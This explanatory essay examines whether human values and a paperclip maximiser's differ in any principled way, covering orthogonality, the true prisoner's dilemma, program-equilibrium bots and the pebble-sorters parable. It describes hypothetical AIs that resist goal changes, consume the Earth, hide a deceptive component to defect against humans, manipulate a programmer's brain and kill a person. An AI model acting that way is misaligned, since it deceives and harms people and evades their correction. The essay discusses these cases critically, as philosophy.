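# A human and a paperclip maximiser: whether their values differ in any principled way, and what value uncertainty changes

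## The two agents and the question

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent, usually an artificial intelligence, whose only final aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. Some writers call it Clippy. It can plan and do science, and it is not malicious in the ordinary sense. It may be pleasant to people for as long as that yields paperclips. The example began in discussions of the risks of AI, where it illustrates how a very capable machine could pursue something that people find pointless.

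A human would see a universe full of paperclips as a waste, and a paperclip maximiser would see a universe full of happy people in much the same way. This raises a general question about values, which is whether there is any reason to favour one agent that doesn't already rest on that agent's own values. A further question is whether the answer changes once each agent admits that its values may be mistaken.

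### Where the paperclips came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser to the academic literature in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He described a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

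Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls coming up with the paperclip maximiser himself, though he told the author Sam Harris that the idea may have been Bostrom's. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) is a transcript of their podcast conversation. In Yudkowsky's account, someone had asked what right humans have to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since whatever such minds create will surely be worthwhile. He replied that he feared an AI with a "randomly rolled" set of preferences that happened to be best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. His version doesn't involve a factory. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in passing in a mailing-list post in March 2003, and Bostrom presented his paper that summer, so the dates do little to settle who thought of the idea first.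 On the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, an older page, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom, while its successor, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits Yudkowsky.

The change of title reflects a disagreement about what goes wrong in the story. Many readers took it to be about people who give a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the makers aim at one goal, but the machine's internal processes produce another that nobody chose.

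The example uses paperclips partly because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and because paperclips carry little emotional load, whereas a goal like curing cancer or winning wars would set readers arguing about its merits. Yudkowsky told Harris that paperclips stand for "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". He meant that even a person ready to find value in ways of life that nobody now understands could look at a paperclip indefinitely and still find it pointless. This is a human judgement, and the maximiser has no reason to accept it.

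### Utility functions and terminal values

Discussions of the case use the vocabulary of decision theory. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI existential safety, traces this to the 2000s, when people working on the risks of AI began modelling AI systems as rational agents that act to maximise expected value. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Because most actions have uncertain results, the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

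In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes the maximiser's utility as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A paperclip that lasts twice as long counts double. The billionth paperclip counts as much as the first, so the agent always wants more.

Suppose that only three outcomes are possible, and that all paperclips last equally long.

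| Outcome | Human's utility | Maximiser's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A thriving town with 10 paperclips in its drawers | 100 | 10 |
| A warehouse of 1,000 paperclips and no people | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bare rubble | 0 | 0 |

One lever produces the town for certain. Another produces the warehouse with a probability of 10 per cent and rubble otherwise. For the human, the town lever has an expected utility of 100 and the warehouse lever 0, so the human pulls the town lever. For the maximiser, the town lever has an expected utility of 10 and the warehouse lever 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100, so it pulls the warehouse lever. If the chance of the warehouse falls to 0.5 per cent, the warehouse lever's expected utility for the maximiser falls to 5, and both agents pull the town lever.

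The two agents then do the same thing for different reasons. The human wants the town for its own sake, or for the sake of the lives in it, which makes it a terminal value. The maximiser wants the town only for the ten paperclips that come with it. Most of what a maximiser did, such as gathering metal, earning money and studying physics, would likewise be only a means to paperclips.

The numbers in the table also cannot be compared directly between the two agents. Multiplying every number in the maximiser's column by ten would not change which levers it pulls. Its 1,000 beside the human's 100 therefore does not show that it wants the warehouse ten times as much as the human wants the town. An outsider who hoped to settle the matter by adding the columns would first need a way to convert one agent's scale into the other's, and neither agent's choices provide one.

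### How a clever agent could want only paperclips

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the orthogonality thesis its usual form, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently. If the thesis is right, an agent intelligent enough to convert a planet into paperclips need not notice that the project is silly, though many people's first reaction is that it would. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

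Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* defends the thesis by supposing that aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips while still growing food, so a mind can evidently do this reasoning. The weak form of the thesis is that somewhere among all possible designs there is an agent that does the same reasoning without payment, because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The thesis does not cover goals that are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

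All this concerns whether such agents could exist, not whether they are likely to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses some writers of moving from the first claim to the second without justification. Other critics doubt that an agent with such an empty aim could count as fully rational.

### The same complaint from both sides

Assuming the maximiser is possible, it would rate the town 10 out of a possible 1,000, while a human would value the warehouse the same as rubble. Each could tell the other, in exactly the same words, "The world you want throws away nearly everything that matters, and you fail to see it only because of how you came to be."

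Yudkowsky argues that the resemblance is only partial. He draws on David Hume's observation that nobody can derive an "ought" statement from "is" statements without assuming some other "ought". He told Harris that the maximiser works only with "is" questions, rather than with a different set of oughts. It works out how many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce a great many. A system that keeps answering these questions and then carries out the policy it finds is a complete paperclip maximiser, and it never needs a notion of what it should do.

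Harris asked why the same is not true of people, and said he thinks it is. In his view, moral talk is a roundabout way of discussing what happens to conscious creatures. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky answered that Harris's mind is built to care about this sort of thing, just as the maximiser is built to respond to facts about paperclips. On the narrow point, this looks more like a concession than a rebuttal. Both agents take in facts and act on those that their makeup connects to action. It remains open whether the human word "should" refers to anything beyond that makeup.

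Call the ordering behind human talk of better and worse V, and the maximiser's ordering P. Yudkowsky argues that the maximiser's indifference to V is not evidence either way about whether V is more justified than P. Even so intelligent a machine would not be expected to notice if V were more justified, because "more justified" brings in a further ordering, one that ranks systems of value against each other, and the maximiser does not compute that ordering either. When it rewrites its own code, it evaluates the new code by how many paperclips it will lead to.

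This seems right, but it only removes a bad reason for thinking that the two agents are on a par, without giving a reason to think that they are not. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat and someone who believes that it is round can also accuse each other in identical words, but the shape of the Earth makes one of them correct. The point at issue is whether anything could settle the dispute over paperclips in the same way.

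### What "asymmetry" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "asymmetry" for quite different things.

The two agents' values differ factually in structure. A human wants many things that conflict with each other, while the maximiser wants only one. Yudkowsky told Harris that humans may also report different values as they become smarter, whereas a maximiser's would not change. Both agents can accept these differences, but the differences don't show whose values deserve more weight without a further premise, such as that varied values, or values that grow with understanding, deserve more. Humans tend to find that premise attractive. A maximiser has no reason to adopt it, and if it argued this way, it could favour singleness of purpose instead.

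Each agent also prefers its own values. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the murders and regards them as bad. A maximiser offered a pill that would make it care about people also refuses, because it foresees fewer paperclips. Bostrom had made the general point in 2003 that an agent judges its options, including changing its top goal, by the goal it has at the time. So each agent's values give it an excellent reason to favour itself, and these reasons are equally good but support opposite conclusions.

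A principled asymmetry between the agents is a difference that would justify favouring one agent's values without already assuming those values. Only such a difference would settle the dispute. It need not persuade the maximiser, since a consideration can justify a conclusion without persuading everyone who hears it.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything could support such a justification. Normative realism is the view that some facts about what agents should do hold regardless of what those agents care about. If such facts exist, they might favour the human, though the definition does not guarantee it. Normative anti-realism is the view that either what an agent should do depends on what that agent or the speaker cares about, or there are no facts about what agents should do.

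The orthogonality thesis does not settle which of these views is right. It is about which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky insists that it implies neither that all moralities are equally well founded nor anything in favour of paperclips. Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts which motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be excellent at working out how to achieve its ends yet lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts fully. The thesis does conflict with the claim that every mind that understands what is right must be motivated by it, if a maximiser can count as understanding what is right.

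### Three ways for a utility function to be mistaken

In the second half of the question, each agent admits that it may have the wrong utility function. "Wrong" here has three senses, and a utility function can be wrong in one sense without being wrong in the others.

An agent can misjudge what it values, and humans are the obvious candidates. Someone might spend twenty years pursuing a promotion, get it, and find that they had wanted their father's approval. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are, and in the 2003 paper he writes that a human may have no top goal at all.

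A utility function can also differ from the one that its designer intended. This happens in Bostrom's case because the programmers specify the wrong goal, and in Yudkowsky's because the machine acquires a goal that its programmers never specified. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the second possibility in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, says that the chapter implicitly covers the question of why an AI trained to be helpful would turn out to want the wrong things.

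Finally, a utility function can be wrong by a standard that depends on neither the agent nor its maker, if such a standard exists. Bostrom leaves open whether one does. He writes that, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately than people can.

A single case separates the three. A warlord commissions a machine whose only aim is to cause his prisoners pain. An engineer mistakenly types a minus instead of a plus, so the machine's only aim is to relieve their pain. The machine can read its own code and knows exactly what it wants, so it has not misjudged its values. But it is not what the warlord intended. If there is also an independent standard, and relieving pain satisfies it, then the machine's utility function is mistaken only in relation to its designer's intention. Without the engineer's error,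 the machine would have matched that intention but been wrong by the independent standard.

An agent that takes any of these possible mistakes seriously has value uncertainty, meaning it is unsure which utility function it has, was meant to have, or ought to have. One kind is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. The paperclip maximiser, as Yudkowsky defines it, has no value uncertainty. It can be unsure how many paperclips an action will produce, but it has no reason to question whether paperclips are the right thing to count.

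## A one-shot game between humanity and a paperclip maximiser

In the lever example, each agent chose alone. Yudkowsky's post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008) puts humanity and a paperclip maximiser into a game, where the result for each side depends on what both do.

Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce substance S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use it to make paperclips. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot influence it by offering to make paperclips in ours or threatening to destroy them. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Just before the link between the dimensions collapses, each side has one chance to defect by seizing an extra share of substance S, which destroys some of the material.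 Leaving the extra share alone counts as cooperating.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Humanity saves a billion more people, and the maximiser gets one more paperclip. But if both defect, each gets half of what it would have had if both had cooperated.

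This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other agents decide. Yudkowsky chose the quantities to make readers indignant that anything would weigh billions of lives against a couple of paperclips.

### Why Yudkowsky dropped the prisoners

In the story that gives the problem its name, the police hold two partners in crime separately, and each faces a year in prison. Either can testify against the other, which takes a year off his own sentence and adds two years to his partner's. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve two. If only one testifies, he goes free and his partner serves three years.

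The audience has to suppose that the prisoners are entirely selfish. Yudkowsky thinks people can't do this, any more than jurors can pretend not to know how something turned out. Even moderate sympathy removes the dilemma. Testifying saves a prisoner one year and costs his partner two, so a prisoner who minds his partner's years more than half as much as his own prefers to stay silent whatever his partner does. Humanity would escape the dilemma over substance S in this way only if people valued a paperclip at more than half a billion lives.

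In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the entries in a payoff table should already reflect everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. He wrote that nearly every textbook gets this right, but students keep misunderstanding it. Yudkowsky replied that this was his complaint. The usual illustration puts years or dollars where the utilities belong, he said, and telling people to imagine utilities doesn't help until they have an example in which the amounts shown match the utilities. Hanson accepted that the new example made the point clearer, but he would still start beginners on the old one.

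So they disagreed about teaching, not about the theory. But Hanson's rule affects how to read the table above, because the table lists lives and paperclips rather than utilities. It describes a prisoner's dilemma only if humanity would rather save three billion people by defecting on a cooperative maximiser than save two billion by cooperating with it. A player with strong enough scruples about taking advantage of a cooperator would prefer to save the two billion, and the game would then not be a prisoner's dilemma.

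### The view from the other side

Another commenter wrote a dialogue between the players. The human asks why the maximiser cares about three paperclips when it has already made trillions, and calls them a rounding error. The maximiser is appalled that anyone could talk about paperclips like that. It then asks why humans care about a billion lives when billions of other people are running virtually the same algorithm, and the human is appalled too.

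Each side has tried to minimise the other's loss using a rule the other doesn't follow. The human's remark fails because the maximiser's utility is linear in paperclips, and the maximiser's fails because people don't regard one person as a spare copy of another.

The stakes are also less lopsided than they look, because the condition for escaping the dilemma through sympathy is the same for both players. The maximiser would have to value a billion lives at more than half a paperclip, and the human would have to value a paperclip at more than half a billion lives. To a human, the first sounds like a tiny concession and the second sounds monstrous. As with the levers, though, the payoffs provide no common scale on which lives outweigh paperclips.

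One commenter tried to supply a scale by suggesting that an impartial observer would value a billion lives the same as one paperclip, and so would want both sides to cooperate. In the commenter's view, humans resist only because they are in the game. A critic replied that giving up billions of lives to satisfy a process that feels nothing is not impartial, and that such an observer would soon run into inconsistencies.

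In the table as it stands, mutual cooperation gives the highest total only if a paperclip is worth between half a billion and two billion lives. Removing the word "billion" gives a second game, in which a paperclip must be worth between half a life and two lives for the same to be true. No single exchange rate fits both games. A further reply held that the observer gives up nothing it values, since it doesn't share human values. That may be so, but then the observer is just a third party with its own preferences, and the fact that it prefers cooperation has no special authority over the other two parties.

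### Whether to defect

In classical game theory, the rational move is to defect. Neither side's move can affect the other's, and defecting gives a better result against either move, so defection dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. If both sides follow this reasoning, humanity saves one billion people instead of the two billion that mutual cooperation would have saved. Many commenters still accepted the case for defecting. When one of them wrote that he agreed with defecting, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he himself would defect.

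The case for cooperating starts from the idea that two choices can be connected even if neither causes the other. A commenter gave the example of a computer that calculates that an enormous number is prime. From that result, one can conclude that an identical computer a light year away will get the same answer, although no signal passes between them. If humanity and the maximiser reason about the game the same way, each can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's.

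Suppose each side expects the other's choice to match its own with probability p. If humanity cooperates, it saves two billion people with probability p and nobody otherwise, so the expected number, in billions, is 2p. If it defects, it saves one billion with probability p and three billion with probability 1 − p, so the expected number is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperating does better when 2p > 3 − 2p, which means p must be greater than 3/4. The maximiser's calculation is the same, with paperclips in place of billions of lives.

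The figure of 3/4 arises because defecting always gains a player one extra unit, while the other side's cooperation always gains it two. Cooperating is therefore better only if it raises the probability that the other side cooperates by more than 50 percentage points, for instance from just under 25 per cent to just over 75 per cent. The two thresholds are identical because Yudkowsky chose matching, evenly spaced quantities and because the calculation counts every life equally. If people thought saving the first billion lives mattered more than saving the third billion, humanity's threshold could shift, but its ranking of the four outcomes would not.

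Someone who judges acts only by what they cause will reject the calculation. Even someone who accepts it needs a reason to put p above 3/4. To supply one, some commenters argued that two rational players in the same position must choose alike, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better. Another commenter called this circular because it assumes that the maximiser won't defect if humanity cooperates. Even if the argument leads humanity to cooperate, the maximiser can still defect and collect three paperclips, which would not be irrational for a paperclip maximiser.

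### Superrationality

The appeal to shared rationality is much older than Yudkowsky's post. In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called it superrationality and compared it to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reasoning alone determines the right move in a prisoner's dilemma, he argued, it determines the same move for everyone who reasons correctly. Either all of them cooperate or all of them defect, and each does better if all cooperate. Each superrational player relies on the others being rational, on the others relying on this too, and so on indefinitely.

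Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends, with *Scientific American* paying the winnings. Each friend sent him one letter, C or D, which served as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

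Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, defected without any qualms. Some of the cooperators also disappointed Hofstadter, because he thought they had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, said he would rather be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than trick someone else into buying it.

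With those payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two of the friends picked at random would have made the same choice about 56 per cent of the time. This is a crude measure, since most of them were not reasoning in the way Hofstadter wanted. But they were all human and all knew him, so they had more in common than humanity has with a paperclip maximiser. Hofstadter's argument is about ideal reasoners, however, and the maximiser may well be closer to that ideal than his friends were, in which case humanity is the player more likely to fall short of it.

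Hofstadter also noticed that doubt spreads quickly among clever players. Someone who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, and that they have realised the same about everyone else. He described this "reverberant doubt" for a different game, but it applies here too. If humanity suspects that the maximiser puts p below 3/4, it has a reason to expect defection, and the maximiser can reason the same way about humanity.

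### Programs that read each other's code

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently and exploit those who play badly. Otherwise, he wrote, rational players risk being like the bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was correct. One response is to let the players inspect each other before they move.

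*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This cooperation is fragile because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the two defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

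A more flexible program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the mathematics is sound. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

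Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gives the answer. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Now take the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If the statement is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each will cooperate.
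2. The system can prove step 1 from the programs' code. In other words, it can prove that if the statement is provable, then it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds the proof, and they do.

A real program would have to stop searching at some point, but according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), two copies with a high enough search limit still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a related program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, which is close to Hofstadter's reasoning.

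The two FairBots don't need to use the same programming language or even the same formal system, and the players who submit them don't need to share any values. FairBot's code doesn't mention lives or paperclips, so humanity and the maximiser could submit the same program, one to save lives and the other to make paperclips.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". The exchange of code has to be perfectly reliable, and the searches might take impossibly long. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium among such programs, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, though no longer the only one. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but analysing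 that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. In Yudkowsky's story, nobody exchanges code, and humanity has none to send.

### Cooperation without friendliness

Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it would gain more by defecting. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

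To show that this isn't as callous as it sounds, they imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, so it has "cooperated" by not doing so. Nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return, because the virus would have behaved the same way regardless. Less comfortably, the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser has no obligation to return the cooperation of people who cooperate on principle whatever it does.

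Nate Soares makes a similar argument about logical decision theories, under which an agent considers that other agents' actions may depend on its decision even without a causal link. Some people had hoped that a maximiser following such a theory would leave humanity something out of a spirit of cooperation. Soares replies that it cooperates with a similar agent to get more paperclips, not because it likes cooperating. It will normally defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He allows an exception for a maximiser that mostly expects to meet opponents who punish such defection, but he doubts that the real world is like that.

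The maximiser would have a reason to cooperate if its partner's choice depended on what the maximiser will actually do. Humans who cannot read its mind can only guess, and their guess will be the same whether or not it means to cooperate. Soares imagines a maximiser with a hidden component that only a more capable partner would detect. It could cooperate with partners who find the component and defect against humans who overlook it.

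If Soares is right, the maximiser's intelligence does not by itself justify putting p above 3/4. The maximiser might follow exactly the reasoning that humans hope for, see that the human decision doesn't depend on its own, and defect. Existing AI systems provide a little evidence in the same direction. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which language models that were better at reasoning defected more readily in one-shot games. These models are not paperclip maximisers, but the result counts against the idea that better reasoning alone leads to cooperation.

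### What the payoffs leave out

The two sides have the same threshold and the same temptation, but this doesn't show that their values are equally good. The symmetry comes from the way game theorists describe players. A payoff table records how much each player wants each outcome, but not why. Suppose that humanity's opponent were a hospital that needed substance S for its own patients, or a gang that wanted to poison a reservoir with it. With the same payoffs, the threshold would be 3/4 in both cases, but nobody would infer that the hospital and the gang have equally good aims. This kind of analysis couldn't detect a principled asymmetry between humans and paperclip maximisers even if one exists, so it is no evidence that there isn't one.

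If p is high enough, people cooperate because they expect to save more lives that way, not because they respect paperclips. They would defect if they expected that to save more. The maximiser's cooperation would be equally self-interested.

Yudkowsky also stipulates that the maximiser feels no pleasure in gaining paperclips, no hurt at losing them and no sense of betrayal. This affects humanity's payoffs, because many people would otherwise, rightly or wrongly, count the maximiser's suffering as a reason not to defect. It does not change the maximiser's payoffs, and the maximiser does not care whether humans feel pain.

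Outside the game, Yudkowsky doesn't treat the players as equals. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* he writes that the maximiser should clearly let humanity have all of substance S, but that it "doesn't do what it should, it just maximizes paperclips". A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had endorsed an account of "should" on which the word cannot apply to a paperclip maximiser, so he wasn't entitled to say that this one should give up the substance.

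## The pebble-sorters and the meaning of "should"

The commenter had in mind an account of "should" that Yudkowsky had worked out over the previous few months. LessWrong's *Metaethics* collects the posts, dated June to August 2008. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. One of the posts, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, is a parable about a species with values almost as narrow as the paperclip maximiser's.

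### Correct heaps

The pebble-sorters want to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. In their view, the only good reason to eat, have children or go to work is to help with the sorting. None of them can explain what makes a heap correct. They easily judge small heaps, such as those of 23 or 29 pebbles, but often disagree about larger ones. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more like it. Over the following centuries, educated opinion turned against 91, and the pebble-sorters scattered all these heaps with some regret, including Biko's original, made from 91 different gemstones.

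Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. It ended when a philosopher persuaded even the losing side by placing a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out the rule, and one commenter didn't notice it until another reader mentioned primes. A correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles, a number divisible only by 1 and itself. Since 1957 = 19 × 103, anyone could lay out the disputed heap as 19 rows of 103. Most pebble-sorters regard "But… 13!" as a good argument against Biko because 91 = 7 × 13.

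A pebble-sorter can therefore be wrong by its own standard. The two countries had the same values. Both accepted and rejected small heaps in the same pattern, but one misapplied that pattern to a number too large to judge by intuition. Another commenter imagines a machine that has discovered the rule and recommends a heap of 108,301, which is prime. The number seems so strange to the pebble-sorters that their legislatures debate it for ten years, but the machine would be right about what they value. A human who told them that heaps don't matter would be making a different criticism, which no fact about pebbles could support.

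Some pebble-sorting philosophers, the Heap Relativists, deny that there has been any progress. They think that opinions about heaps have only drifted, and that nothing makes 91 incorrect. They are wrong about 91, which has always been divisible by 7. But they would have a stronger case if they claimed only that nothing requires anyone to care about primes. A commenter on the parable made the same distinction for humans. He wrote that, given the human moral system, its verdicts are no more arbitrary than the claim that a number is prime, but nothing in the universe picked out that system for humans to have.

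### What the parable says about clever machines

The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence, and most of them aren't worried. They assume that a superintelligence would immediately see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. Even if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, they think, it would have become smart enough to notice the mistake and rewrite its own goal. They associate intelligence with correct heaps because their nearest evolutionary relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, and fish make no heaps at all.

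One reader objected that a superintelligence would easily work out that the pebble-sorters were looking for primes. Others replied that it might know this and not care. The reader had also worked it out, presumably without coming to care about sorting pebbles.

Yudkowsky and Soares open the fifth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a version of the story in which intelligent aliens care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the story to attack the assumption that any sufficiently clever mind would come to share its makers' standard. In the book, he and Soares use it to argue that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people. Their reason is that there are so many other things to want, which is also why most evolved species would not choose to have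 a large prime number of stones in every home.

One reader of the book objected that although a narrow target is easier to miss, its narrowness doesn't show that people who aim at it will miss. That seems right, so the prediction needs a further reason to think that AI developers aim badly. Yudkowsky and Soares try to provide one in the book's preceding chapter, on why training produces goals that nobody intended. Either way, the prediction is about which minds are likely to exist, so it doesn't help decide whether the nest-builders or the humans have better values. The 2008 posts are still the source to consult on that question.

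### "Right" as the name of a fixed standard

In those posts Yudkowsky argues that "right", when a human says it, names a particular standard. It includes everything people care about on reflection, such as life, happiness, fairness and freedom, and the ways arguments can change their minds. The standard is far too complicated for anyone to write down, but people can still use the word competently, just as the pebble-sorters can talk about correct heaps without having heard of prime numbers.

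Yudkowsky argues that this standard doesn't change when people do. In "Morality as Fixed Computation", he imagines a machine told to do what its programmer wants. If the programmer wants something difficult, the machine may find it easier to alter his brain so that he wants something easy, and then supply that. The instruction fails because it refers to whatever the programmer wants at the time. Yudkowsky thinks "right" doesn't work this way. If a drug made everyone approve of murder, he thinks people would have stopped caring about what is right, but murder would not have become right, just as a drug that made every pebble-sorter love heaps of 9 would not make 9 prime.

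This separates Yudkowsky's view from a simple kind of relativism, on which "right" means right by the speaker's own standard. If people had evolved to enjoy torture, would torture be right? A relativist of this kind may have to say that it would be right for those people. Yudkowsky can say no, because "right" refers to the standard people actually have, even when they are discussing a world where they have a different one. Philosophers call this rigid designation.

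He also denies that things are right because humans favour them, and in "No License To Be Human" he worries that readers will take him to be saying that. The reason to pull a child out of the path of a train is that the child would otherwise die. Facts about human psychology explain why people respond to that reason, but they are not a further reason to save the child.

Elsewhere in the series, Yudkowsky considers whether morality is arbitrary. He replies that nobody chose it by rolling dice, and that people don't look for a justification and fail to find one. If someone asks whether people should really do what they should do, he answers yes. This is consistent, but a pebble-sorter who asked whether correct heaps were really the correct ones to build would get an equally firm yes.

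### Disagreement among humans

Richard Chappell, a philosopher reading the series, objected that Bob and Sally contradict each other when he says that abortion is wrong and she says that it isn't, yet they seem to be talking about different things if each person's "wrong" refers to that person's own standard. Yudkowsky replied in "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement" that humans have very similar minds because they belong to the same species. Bob and Sally therefore probably mean the same thing, or nearly the same thing, and at least one of them is mistaken about what it implies. On this view they are like the two countries that fought over 1957.

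Several readers of the parable doubted this. One argued that pebble-sorters would settle all their disputes if they were better at arithmetic, whereas humans have no hidden rule that they all follow. Another compared people who see a pig as a machine for turning corn into meat with people who see it as the moral equal of a human. He found neither position inconsistent and saw no reason to think that either side could ever convince the other.

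If these readers are right, Yudkowsky's account implies that the farmer and the animal-rights campaigner don't disagree about what is right, because each uses "right" for a different standard. This is awkward, since both of them think they disagree. How far people's standards would converge if they knew more and thought for longer is an empirical question. The parable can't help answer it, because Yudkowsky stipulated that the pebble-sorters all track the same property.

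### Why the human and the maximiser do not disagree

Yudkowsky thinks that a human shares no standard with a pebble-sorter or a paperclip maximiser. He concludes that the human doesn't disagree with either of them about what is right. In the lever example, the human says that the town is better, and the maximiser calculates that the warehouse has more paperclips. Both are correct, and each can accept what the other has said. They are in conflict only because they can't both have what they want.

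This is supposed to give the human an advantage. Only the human is trying to do what is right, so the maximiser hasn't failed at it. A commenter illustrated this with an invented standard, "murdermax", which ranks histories of the world higher the more murders they contain. By that standard, people should kill each other as often as possible. Nobody thinks that this gives anyone even a weak reason to commit murder, or that "murdermax" is a rival theory of morality.

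Readers of the series began to write "h-right" for what satisfies the human standard and "p-right" for what satisfies the pebble-sorters' standard. They then argued about whether Yudkowsky thought pebble-sorter morality was inferior, or only h-inferior. The argument ended when they agreed that he would see no difference. One of them said adding "h-" to "right" was like calling a city "h-Boston", because humans gave the word its meaning and the prefix adds nothing.

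The same reader offered a second comparison, with a creature that believes any statement written in yellow. Humans call their own evidence "evidence", not "h-evidence" to distinguish it from this creature's "y-evidence". But the creature will sooner or later believe a yellow sign saying that thin ice is safe, and it will fall through. Its method fails at its own aim of forming true beliefs, whereas a pebble-sorter that cares about primes needn't make any false predictions. The comparison would support the human only if values could be wrong about something, as beliefs can be wrong about the ice, and that is the point in dispute.

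### The same speech with a different word

A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* continued the story by having a pebble-sorter make Yudkowsky's argument. A researcher proposes an AI that will identify and apply the standard behind all the pebble-sorters' judgements about heaps. A Heap Relativist asks why anyone should privilege what pebble-sorters happen to want. The researcher replies that "right" means the computation they use to judge heaps, and asks what else it could mean. The relativist points out that humans would be as happy with nine pebbles as with seven. "True, but so what?" says the researcher. "They aren't right." The researcher builds the AI, which eventually turns the relativist's body into part of a heap of 300,007 pebbles.

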